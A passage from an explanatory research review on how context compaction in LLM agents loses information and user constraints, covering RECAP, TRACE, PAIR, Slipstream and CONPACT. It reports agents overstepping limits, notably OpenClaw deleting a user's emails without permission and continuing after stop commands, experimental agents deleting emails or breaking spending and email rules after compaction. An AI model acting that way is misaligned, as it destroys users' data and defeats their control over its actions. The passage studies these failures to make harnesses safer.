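where p(x) is the probability of a token x with the compressed context and q(x) its probability with the full one. D is zero when the two agree. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent can only ask the user or delete a file. With the full history it would ask with probability 0.9, but after compaction this falls to 0.3. Then D = 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03. RECAP adds up this divergence over the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction. Training rewards summaries that lead to a small total, and it also pushes the agent's actions after a compaction towards those it would have taken with the full history.

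Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions per run. Compared with training on task success alone, RECAP raised the average score over four evaluation runs from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. It's less clear that the summaries caused these gains. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points and raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.1, and the large gains appeared only when the actions were trained as well. The SWE-bench Verified result also depended on the weight given to the new signal, and with two of the four weights they tried, RECAP did no better than ordinary training.

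RECAP evaluates each summary only by what happens before the next compaction. If a summary drops a fact that the agent needs two compactions later, the divergence does not penalize the omission. By the second compaction, even the "full" history used for comparison contains the first summary in place of the original steps.

### Summaries vary from one call to the next

A compactor can also produce different summaries of the same history. Cim and colleagues measured this with four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, using text from encyclopedia questions and long chats. Each model summarized the same input ten times with the same prompt at each of six lengths. The table gives the standard deviation of summary length as a percentage of the mean, and the average similarity in meaning between pairs of summaries, where 1 means the same.

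| Model | Length variation, 4K input | Length variation, 96K input | Similarity, 4K input | Similarity, 96K input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.777 | 0.624 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.825 | 0.619 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.652 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.729 | 0.491 |

All four models were less consistent at 96,000 tokens than at 4,000, but consistency didn't fall steadily. Llama-3.3-70B varied by only 26.4% at 64,000 tokens, and with ten summaries per context length, the 171.6% probably comes from one or two extremely long ones. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether a particular fact survived, and none of the models is close to the current frontier. The general result, that the compactor is itself a source of randomness, therefore matters more than the exact figures.

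Longer histories also lose a larger share of their content. As the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, falling from 48% of the input to 3%. In Cim and colleagues' own data, gpt-oss-120B's summaries of a 96,000-token input were about five times as long with a "very detailed" prompt as with a "concise" one, so their conclusion that models largely ignore instructions about length seems too strong.

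Cim and colleagues propose dividing the history into blocks and having parallel model calls summarize one block each. With 4,000-token blocks, gpt-oss-120B kept between 12% and 34% of the encyclopedia text, depending on the prompt, and summaries from smaller blocks preserved more of the information needed to answer questions. They also expect small blocks to make summaries more consistent, because the models' outputs varied less with short inputs. However, each call also receives all the text before its block as background, so the last call's input includes almost the whole history. The measurements with 4,000-token inputs therefore don't show that these summaries would be equally stable. Longer summaries also fill the context window faster, so the next compaction happens sooner.

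Small losses add up over many rounds, as in the earlier example of a condition that each summary kept with probability 0.95. If the compactor keeps a fact with probability 0.9 instead, and the losses are independent, the probability that the fact survives ten compactions is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a detail that is still in the history, the detail is probably gone after seven compactions. For the detail to have a 90% chance of surviving ten, each compaction would have to keep it about 99% of the time.

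The losses are probably not independent. A compactor may always keep some kinds of facts and sometimes drop others. Suppose it always keeps half of the facts and keeps each of the rest with probability 0.8. It then keeps 90% on average at the first compaction, and about 55% survive ten, including only 11% of the second half. But a fact may also become easier to drop as it comes to seem less relevant to the work, which would push survival below the 35% expected from independent losses.

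## What does compaction change in the agent's next actions?

Comparing what an agent does after a compaction with what it would have done with its earlier context is more informative than checking which facts the summary kept. A missing fact does no harm if the agent never needs it, and the agent can still do the wrong thing when the summary has all the right facts. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Nokia made this comparison in two studies in August and September 2026, which introduced the methods TRACE and PAIR. A group at Princeton had already built a similar comparison into a working harness in May.

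### Summarizing old turns or dropping them

The TRACE study, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first tested whether a summary helps more than deleting the oldest turns. It used 147 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps in which the agent writes Python code to do things such as list the payment requests in a copy of Venmo. MiniMax-M3 was both agent and compactor, and the harness used the compaction prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

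With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, deletion worked as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries did better only at 2,000 tokens, where the agent solved 72.8% of the tasks, compared with 42.2% after deletion. Neither method matched the full history. Min and colleagues suggest that deletion does well because it leaves the most recent turns intact, and an AppWorld agent can query the apps again for anything older.

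But the group's other results don't show this rough equality. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's 168 test tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The GPT-5.6 Luna figures come from the PAIR study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent and compactor | Full history | Oldest turns dropped | OpenClaw summaries |
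|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 58.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 53.2% | 78.6% |

The results also varied with task difficulty. MiniMax-M3 did slightly better with deletion on the easy tasks (92.1% against 87.7%) but much worse on the hard ones (33.3% against 60.3%). The better method evidently depends on the model and the task, so the first experiment only weakly supports choosing deletion in general.

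### The same decision with different contexts

To find out how a summary changes individual decisions, Min and colleagues took points in recorded runs after a compaction and rebuilt the context in four ways:

- the full history;
- the previous summary and the exact text of the steps since then;
- the new summary, which covers both;
- the previous summary alone, with the steps since then left out.

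Every version ended with the same later steps, so the agent always faced the same decision. They sampled 24 next actions from each context without executing them, and compared the function calls with those the agent made with the full history. Their measure was the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) is the probability of action x in the altered context and q(x) its probability with the full history. If the agent would log in with probability 0.8 and search the contacts with probability 0.2, and a summary changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, then d = 0.2. Two samples of 24 would differ somewhat even if the contexts were identical, so the researchers corrected for that noise.

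The distance was 0.149 when the agent had the exact text of the latest steps, 0.233 when it had the new summary, and 0.289 when those steps were missing. Leaving the steps out added 0.140 to the distance, and summarizing them avoided only 0.056 of that, so by this measure the summary kept 40% of the steps' influence on the agent. The distance doesn't measure how much harm the summaries did, because an agent can take a different action and still get the right result.

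The difference is easier to interpret when the agent has to decide whether to stop. At the last decision point of recorded runs, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history and 44.6% with a summary under the 2,000-token budget. The gap was largest on tasks that require no answer, where the agent only has to call the function that marks the task as complete. With a summary, it more often kept working or added an unrequested answer.

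When the oldest turns were deleted, the agent stopped in 77.2% of samples, more often than with the full history. The test measures how often the agent stops and whether it uses the required form, but not whether the work is finished, so some of the extra stops may have been premature.

### Errors and repeated calls

In the next experiment, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at 590 compaction boundaries and let the agent take up to five more actions. The agent had either the context from just before the compaction or the new summary and the latest turn. This produced 4,640 short continuations, in which they counted the actions that caused an error and the calls that repeated earlier ones.

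At the first action after compaction, the summary added an average of 0.108 errors, or about one for every nine compactions. It added only 0.031 repeated calls at the first action, but more at the second. That order makes sense if the agent first tries to use a detail it no longer remembers correctly, then repeats an earlier call to look it up.

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a compaction boundary where the agent had already retrieved a page of Venmo payment requests and stored them in Python variables. When the agent continued with the exact history, it requested the next page, found it empty, and went on without an error in all five continuations. With the summary, it also requested the next page, but in four of the five continuations it then used variable names from the summary that did not exist in the session. After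 the error, it fetched the first page again. The data was presumably still in the session, since the agent could print it when it had the exact history.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce reanalyzed all 590 boundaries. At 344 of them, the summary led to more errors or repeated calls within three actions. The average increase was 0.35 per boundary, and first compactions did more harm than later ones. But the scores for single boundaries are noisy. When the researchers split the continuations at each boundary into two halves, the correlation between the halves was only 0.40.

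The study also tested whether a harness could predict a harmful compaction from the agent's recent behavior and postpone it. One simple rule would have prevented 20.6% of the harmful compactions by skipping 16.3% of all compactions. Skipping as many at random would have prevented about 16.3%, so the rule adds very little. More elaborate models did only slightly better, although the released data lacked some obvious predictors, such as the order of the agent's earlier actions and the text of the summaries.

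Repeated work also appears outside AppWorld. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a search agent with a method that compresses the model's stored computations instead of rewriting the text. The share of near-duplicate searches rose from 11.7% to between 16.7% and 21.3%, while answers stayed about as accurate. The method produces no summary, so a badly worded one can't explain the increase. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction hardly changed the behavior of the strongest group, but among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

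### Reliability falls first

An agent often recovers from an extra error, but not every time. In the PAIR study, Min and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 attempt 90 AppWorld tasks three times each with several context budgets. As the budget shrank, pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three runs) fell much faster than pass@3 (the share solved at least once). Many tasks went from being solved every time to being solved only sometimes. Over two runs of the test tasks in the TRACE study, compaction lowered MiniMax-M3's pass^2 from 77.4% to 59.5% and its pass@2 from 94.0% to 83.3%.

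Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If compaction lowers the chance of success on every task from 0.9 to 0.8, pass^3 falls from 0.73 to 0.51, while pass@3 stays above 0.99. If it instead makes one task in nine impossible and doesn't affect the rest, the mean success rate also falls to 0.8, but pass^3 is 0.65 and pass@3 is 0.89. The two-run results for MiniMax-M3 lie between these two cases. Compaction probably made some tasks nearly impossible, but much of the loss came from tasks that the agent could still solve in some runs.

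### Testing one compaction at a time

A run's outcome isn't enough to identify which compactions harmed it, if any did, because the agent might have failed anyway. Min and colleagues therefore used counterfactual continuations to show what would have happened from the same point without the summary. They restored the apps to their state at a compaction boundary and let the agent continue, either from the context it had before the compaction or from the summary. They switched off all later compactions and let each continuation run to the end of the task. With nine continuations of each kind, they could compare both the success rate and the number of remaining steps.

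They applied this to 197 boundaries from 82 AppWorld runs. At 151 boundaries, the summary made the rest of the run longer on average, but it added more than five steps at only 12. The success rate fell by more than 0.5 at only 11 boundaries, for example from eight successes in nine to three in nine. The boundaries that added steps were generally not the ones that reduced success, and the correlation between the two effects was almost zero.

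The outcome of the original run was a poor guide to the quality of its summaries. Of the 67 compaction boundaries in failed runs, 43 had no effect on the success rate, while 27 boundaries in successful runs lowered it. Methods such as ACON, which learn from the difference between whole runs, may therefore attribute a failure to a harmless summary.

Nine continuations is a small number, so some of the measured losses could be due to chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of success with or without the summary, a drop of more than 0.5 would still occur about 1.5% of the time. Even if all 197 boundaries were like that, chance would produce only about three such drops on average, so it is unlikely to account for all 11. Many of the smaller differences could easily be noise.

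The researchers repeated the test on OfficeBench, which involves documents, spreadsheets and email, and on the retail part of τ²-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer.

| Benchmark | Boundaries tested | Longer continuation | Success rate down by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 197 | 151 | 11 |
| OfficeBench | 211 | 109 | 4 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 200 | 95 | 7 |

Severe losses were rare on all three. The evidence that compaction adds steps is much weaker outside AppWorld, because about half of the boundaries might show a higher average step count by chance even if compaction made no difference.

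### How the losses add up

Min and colleagues also prove that the losses at individual boundaries account for the entire difference between runs with and without compaction. Let J(∅) be the expected success rate without compaction and J(C) the rate with compactor C. If Hₜ is the loss of success at boundary t, then

J(C) = J(∅) − E[Σₜ Hₜ],

where E is the average over runs with compaction.

Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time without compaction, and three compactions lower its expected success rate by 0, 15 and 2 percentage points. Its success rate with compaction is then 63%.

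The proof tracks the run's expected success rate at each compaction. Until the first compaction, the run is the same as one without compaction, so its expected success rate is 0.80. The first summary doesn't change this rate, and the agent then continues as it would if no more compactions were coming. The second summary lowers the rate to 0.65, and the third lowers it to 0.63. There are no more compactions after that, so 0.63 is the success rate of the actual runs.

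The losses can be added together only if each one is measured in runs that have already been through the earlier compactions. If the second summary has made success impossible in some runs, the third causes no further loss in them. A better second summary might therefore not raise the success rate by exactly 0.15, because more runs would reach the third compaction still able to succeed, and the third summary could make some of them fail.

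The measurements showed severe losses at a few compaction boundaries, which suggests that a developer could recover much of the lost success by preventing a small number of bad summaries. This uneven pattern does not follow from the formula, which would also hold if every compaction did equal damage.

### Judging a summary by what the agent does next

TRACE and PAIR both use this kind of comparison to rewrite the compactor's prompt. For TRACE, Min and colleagues chose 12 boundaries where the agent had run into errors. The compactor wrote three summaries at each boundary, and the agent continued from every one. The researchers counted the extra errors and repeated calls that followed. They then gave a language model the best and worst summary from each boundary, without the agent's later actions, and had it write five new versions of the prompt. They kept the version with the highest pass^2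 on a separate set of tasks.

On the test tasks, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1% and Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 46.1% to 84.5%. Kimi's new rate is slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history. Better preservation of the history is unlikely to explain why Kimi did better with summaries than with the full history, although such a small difference could be due to chance. The prompt also contains rules specific to AppWorld, such as where to find the user's coworkers and which function ends a task. These rules are already in the agent's instructions, but a summary that repeats them may work as a reminder.

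PAIR looks for boundaries where the summary reduces success by at least 0.5 or adds at least five steps. The model that revises the prompt receives the contexts and the continuations, so it can identify what went wrong. In one task, the user asked how much money his coworkers had sent him on Venmo since a certain date. Before compaction, the agent had found 36 payments from all senders, totaling 1,676. The summary omitted the restriction to coworkers and gave 1,676 as the answer. With the exact history, the agent looked up the coworkers and correctly answered 786 in all three continuations. With the summary, it did so only once.

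The revised prompt requires the compactor to preserve such restrictions and to mark unverified conclusions as tentative. When the researchers had the compactor summarize the same history again, the agent succeeded in all three attempts with the revised prompt and in none with the original, but this was one of the clearest cases. They checked seven boundaries with lost success in this way, and at three of them the defect did not recur when the compactor summarized the history again with the original prompt. Those three bad summaries seem to have been unlucky samples, which a better prompt may make less likely but can't rule out.

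The table shows how much reliability improves when the compactor receives only the agent's history. TRACE's figures are for MiniMax-M3, and PAIR's are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Method and benchmark | Measure | Original prompt | Revised prompt | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, AppWorld | pass^2 | 59.5% | 67.3% | 77.4% |
| PAIR, AppWorld | pass^3 | 68.5% | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| PAIR, OfficeBench | pass^3 | 65.3% | 70.5% | 75.8% |
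| PAIR, τ²-Bench Retail | pass^3 | 55.0% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

PAIR also had a higher pass^3 than ACON on every benchmark, but the difference was statistically significant only on AppWorld. Even there, when the compactor also received the task instructions, requiring ACON to keep the same summary headings reduced PAIR's lead from 7.8 points to 2.4. Adapting a prompt with PAIR took 40 to 91 million tokens. PAIR needs an environment that can be restored, which excludes a live mailbox where the agent has already sent emails.

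*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the comparison while the agent works. When the context reaches the threshold, the compactor writes a summary while the agent continues with the uncompressed history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps in web research or four in coding. A separate language-model call, the judge, checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts the agent used in those steps. If it does, the harness replaces the old history with the summary and keeps the new steps word for word. Otherwise, the harness has the summary repaired first.

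Slipstream raised success rates over ordinary compaction by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. It also made runs 11% to 40% faster because the agent did not have to wait for the compactor. When Chen and colleagues removed the judge, most of the speed gain remained but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the judge seems to have produced the improvement in accuracy.

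The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries in coding tasks, but that may be enough to explain the gain. If a run has five compactions and each has a 7% chance of rejection, the judge will reject at least one summary in about 30% of runs (1 − 0.93⁵).

Slipstream can catch only errors that affect the agent's behavior within a few steps. Of the errors Chen and colleagues identified, 88% on SWE-bench Verified had done so by the third step, and all of those on BrowseComp had done so by the second. But a summary that omits a condition needed 40 steps later would probably pass the judge, and such errors are also harder to trace back to a compaction. TRACE has the same weakness because it covers only five actions. PAIR follows each continuation to the end of the task, whereas RECAP from Jiang and colleagues stops at the next compaction.

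*CompactionRL* (2026) also improves summaries through training, by including them in the agent's reinforcement learning. The summaries became longer and more detailed, and the researchers report that the agent repeated less of its earlier exploration. Part of this gain may come from compressing less, since longer summaries take up more of the context.

### Missing information or bad advice

None of these comparisons fully explains why a summary causes harm. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the compactor omitted information, misstated the agent's progress, or kept information that the agent then failed to use.

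The coworker example shows how hard it is to separate them. The summary omitted the restriction, but the user's original request, which the harness never summarizes, still included it. The agent had the information it needed but gave the wrong answer, presumably because the summary presented 1,676 as the answer.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found more cases like this in 35 failed AppWorld runs. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in the app results, and 3 contradicted those results. Compaction prompts encourage such entries because many of them require the compactor to do some planning: 21 of 29 prompts from widely used agents ask for decisions or next steps. About two-thirds of the to-do items in the summaries had no source in the app results or the previous summary.

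An unsupported entry isn't necessarily wrong, since even a sensible plan won't appear in an app's output. Min and Chen got stronger evidence by removing the unsupported entries from each summary and changing nothing else, which raised pass^3 by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models. At least some of the harm must therefore come from what the compactor adds.

Chen and colleagues, however, attribute about 90% of the failures they studied to omission. They used different models and tasks, but the disagreement may also come partly from how failures are labeled. For example, the coworker summary lacked a restriction and contained a wrong answer, so it could count as an omission, an addition or both.

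Telling the agent not to treat a summary as instructions may not be enough. Hermes, another open-source agent, puts such a notice at the top of every summary. In the TRACE study, MiniMax-M3 solved 65.2% of the test tasks with Hermes's summaries and 71.4% with OpenClaw's. However, the two prompts differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notice.

### From small tests to long runs

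Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark, AppWorld, and from a few researchers who worked together on several of the papers. Losing information may also do less harm in AppWorld than elsewhere, because the agent can usually recover it.

An agent may fail to recover lost information even when it can look it up again. In another test in the PAIR study, GPT-5.6 Luna used a search tool to answer eight questions and submitted all the answers together. It got 40.9% of the answers exactly right with its full history and 37.2% with OpenClaw summaries. When the harness dropped the oldest turns instead, accuracy fell to 14.0%, and the average run grew from 18.5 steps to 45.1.

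The context budgets are a bigger concern. Without compaction, GPT-5.6 Luna's AppWorld runs took about 12 steps and peaked at 12,500 tokens on average, which would fit easily into any current model's window. Min and colleagues set budgets of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens to force two or three compactions per task. It isn't clear whether compaction at 160,000 tokens would do more harm or less. In the examples used to revise TRACE's prompt, compaction removed only about 70% of the text, compared with the usual 90 to 99%, which suggests that more would be lost in real runs.

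But a model has more trouble using a history of 160,000 tokens than one of 12,500, so replacing a long history with a summary could help. *Same Context, Different Agents* offers a hint of this. On one benchmark, GLM gained 7.1 points from compaction on tasks where its full history had overflowed the window and only 0.9 points on the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Once a history no longer fits in the window, the agent can't continue from the exact text, so there is no counterfactual continuation to compare with the one from the summary.

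## Do a user's instructions survive compaction?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had begun deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". She told it to stop three times from her phone, but it kept going until she killed the processes on the computer that ran it. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

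This explanation is Yue's own, and she had some doubts about it. Before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report and has no independent finding. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the compaction. They may not have reached the model while it was working.

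### Side constraints

The incident led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to study what they call side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. A side constraint is a user's requirement or preference about how an agent carries out a task. It continues to apply in later steps until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends. In the request "Email Sarah that I'll be late, but from now on show me every draft before you send it," the goal is to tell Sarah that the user will be late, and the side constraint is to show the user every draft before sending it.

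The goal makes sense without the constraint, so a compactor can omit the constraint and still write a summary that lets the agent carry on. In its documented compaction prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the agent continue, such as "the state, next steps, learnings", and doesn't mention constraints. Salle and colleagues suggest that models drop constraints because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly. Summaries also have very little room for constraints. In Wang and colleagues' tests, language models reduced histories of 100,000 tokens to summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens.

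OpenClaw's compaction prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, and Codex's prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also calls for them. But when Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with OpenClaw's prompt, 15 of 20 summaries omitted the user's instruction to wait.

### The inbox experiment

For this test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, mostly from the Enron archive. The user asked it to go through every email and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The delete tool had no approval check, so the instruction was the only safeguard. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history once, when the history passed 100,000 tokens. After that, a scripted user sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorized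 a deletion.

The researchers produced 20 summaries in this way and continued from each one with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the constraint.

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions that began from a summary without the constraint, and in 8% of the 25 that began from a summary with it. Most agents without the constraint still deleted nothing, perhaps because their summaries still described the task as suggesting deletions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary instead described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

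The sample is smaller than it looks, because each summary was used in five sessions and the result before compaction comes from only 20 histories. The experiment also has no sessions that went past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some agents might have started deleting at that length even without compaction. Another comparison avoids this problem by using the same summaries and mailboxes but restating the constraint in the first message after compaction. Unauthorized deletions then occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30, so the missing constraint probably caused many of them.

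*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar result for company rules, including a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a $100 spending limit. Seven models each made 27 attempts at tasks that invited a violation, and code checked their tool calls. No model broke a rule when its full history was available. After one compaction, violation rates averaged 30% and ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

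GLM-5.1 did well because its summaries usually kept the rule. It broke the rule in 1 of 15 trials with its own summaries, but in 8 of 15 with DeepSeek's. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it and never when Chen put it back. Chen deliberately set tight limits on summary length, which made summaries more likely to drop the rule. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%.

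### How often summaries keep a constraint

Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, a set of tests that inserts a constraint into a long history, compacts the history, and checks what is left. The histories cover chats, work with tools, and long research tasks. There are 15 constraints, three of each type.

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | what the agent may do | draft emails but never send them |
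| Information | what it may reveal or pass on | leave the user's name out of replies and tool calls |
| Process | how it reaches an answer | search the web before answering |
| Preference | which of several valid options it picks | use metric units |
| Output | the form of the reply | use bullet points only |

By default, the user's first message gave the constraint, introduced by "For the rest of this session". Each scenario had 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens each, and each compactor was tested 750 times per scenario.

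The table shows retention, the share of compacted contexts in which the constraint still appears as an instruction. GPT-5.4 judged whether it did, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 cases that both assessed.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
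| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average of these 24 figures, 17%, is the paper's headline result, but it isn't typical of any of the compactors. The two methods that write no summary kept almost nothing. Summaries by open models kept about 9% of the constraints on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%. However, GPT-5.4-mini had histories more than twice as long and faced fewer tests. It is the only proprietary model in the table, and it isn't a flagship.

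GPT-5.4-mini's results with OpenClaw's prompt range from 98.0% to 6.7%. A research history contains only one or two user messages, so a constraint in the first is hard to miss, while a chat history contains hundreds. Wang and colleagues also made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a compactor might reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date, despite the words "for the rest of this session". But the joining can't explain all of the loss, because open models kept fewer than 20% of the constraints in the 100,000-token research histories too, and each of those came from a single run.

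The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

Other evidence suggests that coding agents lose fewer of their users' instructions than this. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 real Claude Code sessions and found that about 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Frontier models also drop such rules on long benchmarks, as the next section explains.

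### From retention to compliance

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues added a new request after the compacted context and gave gpt-oss-120b two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. If the user had asked to see drafts first, for example, the model had to choose between showing the draft and sending the email. The researchers then compared its score with two others, one from the full history without the constraint and one from a compacted context with the constraint added at the end. They define effective retention as

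E = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀),

where c is compliance after compaction, c₀ is compliance without the constraint, and c₁ is compliance with it added at the end. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use scenario, E = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. Compaction had thus removed about 72% of the effect that the constraint could have had.

Choosing between two answers is a crude test of an agent, so the researchers also let the model write freely or call tools for six of the constraints. It complied 31.8% of the time after compaction, only slightly more than the 27.8% without any constraint. When the researchers added the constraint after the summary, it complied 99.7% of the time. The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

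However, a model can still comply with instructions that compaction removes. For the GitHub constraints, compliance stayed between 80% and 86% after compaction, even with LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than 1% of them. Many of these constraints probably either matched what the model would have done anyway or had already shaped the work.

### Length, placement and repetition

Compaction removes a larger share of a long history than of a short one, and it also removed a larger share of the constraints in longer histories. In the tool-use scenario, up to about 90% of constraints survived in a 10,000-token history, and the survival rate fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens.

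Placement matters as well. The next table shows retention for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt in the same scenario.

| History | First user message | Middle | Last user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | 57% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues argue that whether a constraint survives depends on its distance from the compaction prompt, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history helped only early constraints, which it brings much closer to the prompt, while barely moving late ones. If they are right, rules that users state at the beginning are at greater risk of being lost.

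Compacting earlier may not help more instructions survive, because it means compacting more often. If an early constraint has a 59% chance of surviving each compaction at 50,000 tokens, its chance of surviving two is 0.59², or 35%, about the same as its chance of surviving one compaction at 100,000 tokens. The researchers measured only single compactions, so the real figure for two could be higher or lower.

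Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive compaction. Opening with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% in one setting, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%, but using both was no better than using the first alone. When the constraint was repeated in different messages, retention rose quickly up to about 10 repetitions and very little after 30, though few users would repeat themselves that often.

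### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tried to improve retention by adding an instruction to Anthropic's compaction prompt to preserve every user constraint that should still apply. In the chat scenario, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, but compaction still dropped most constraints.

Their main proposal takes the job away from the compactor. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, keeps a separate list of constraints during the run:

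1. After each user message, the harness gives this model the message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list. The reply is there only to clarify phrases such as "do that going forward".
2. The model looks for instructions that would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It ignores instructions for the current task and anything it is unsure about.
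3. It rewrites each new constraint as one sentence, and the harness adds it to the list unless it is already there.
4. At compaction, the compactor summarizes the history as usual, and the harness appends the list to the summary.

The list never passes through the compactor, so later compactions can't wear it down. The table gives averages over the compactors.

| Scenario | Retention, summary alone | Retention, list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, summary and list |
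|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Chen tested a simpler version that reinserts the exact text of the rules after every compaction. This eliminated violations in all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a test of three of those models. A harness can also protect a rule by putting it in a system message that is excluded from compaction. Chen found no increase in violations for such rules, whereas violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from the user.

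The extractor might still have missed Yue's instruction. "Don't action until I tell you to" applied to one task, and the extractor ignores instructions for the current task. The constraints in CONPACT were easier to recognize because, by default, they were explicitly worded to cover the whole session. Wang and colleagues did not try the extractor in the inbox experiment, where they restated the constraint themselves. The extractor was also weakest on action constraints, the type that matters most here. In chats, it kept 82.7% of them, compared with 95.3% of constraints on the form of a reply.

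The retention figures count missed constraints but not instructions that the extractor wrongly treats as permanent. The procedure also has no step for removing a constraint that the user withdraws, so "never delete anything" could stay on the list after the user has approved the deletions.

### Obeying a constraint that is still there

Part of the extractor's success comes from where the list is placed. When gpt-oss-120b had the full history with the constraint in its first message, it complied 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with more than 93% when the constraint came right before the new request. The compliance test doesn't cover what happens in a real run, where thousands of tokens of new work soon follow the list.

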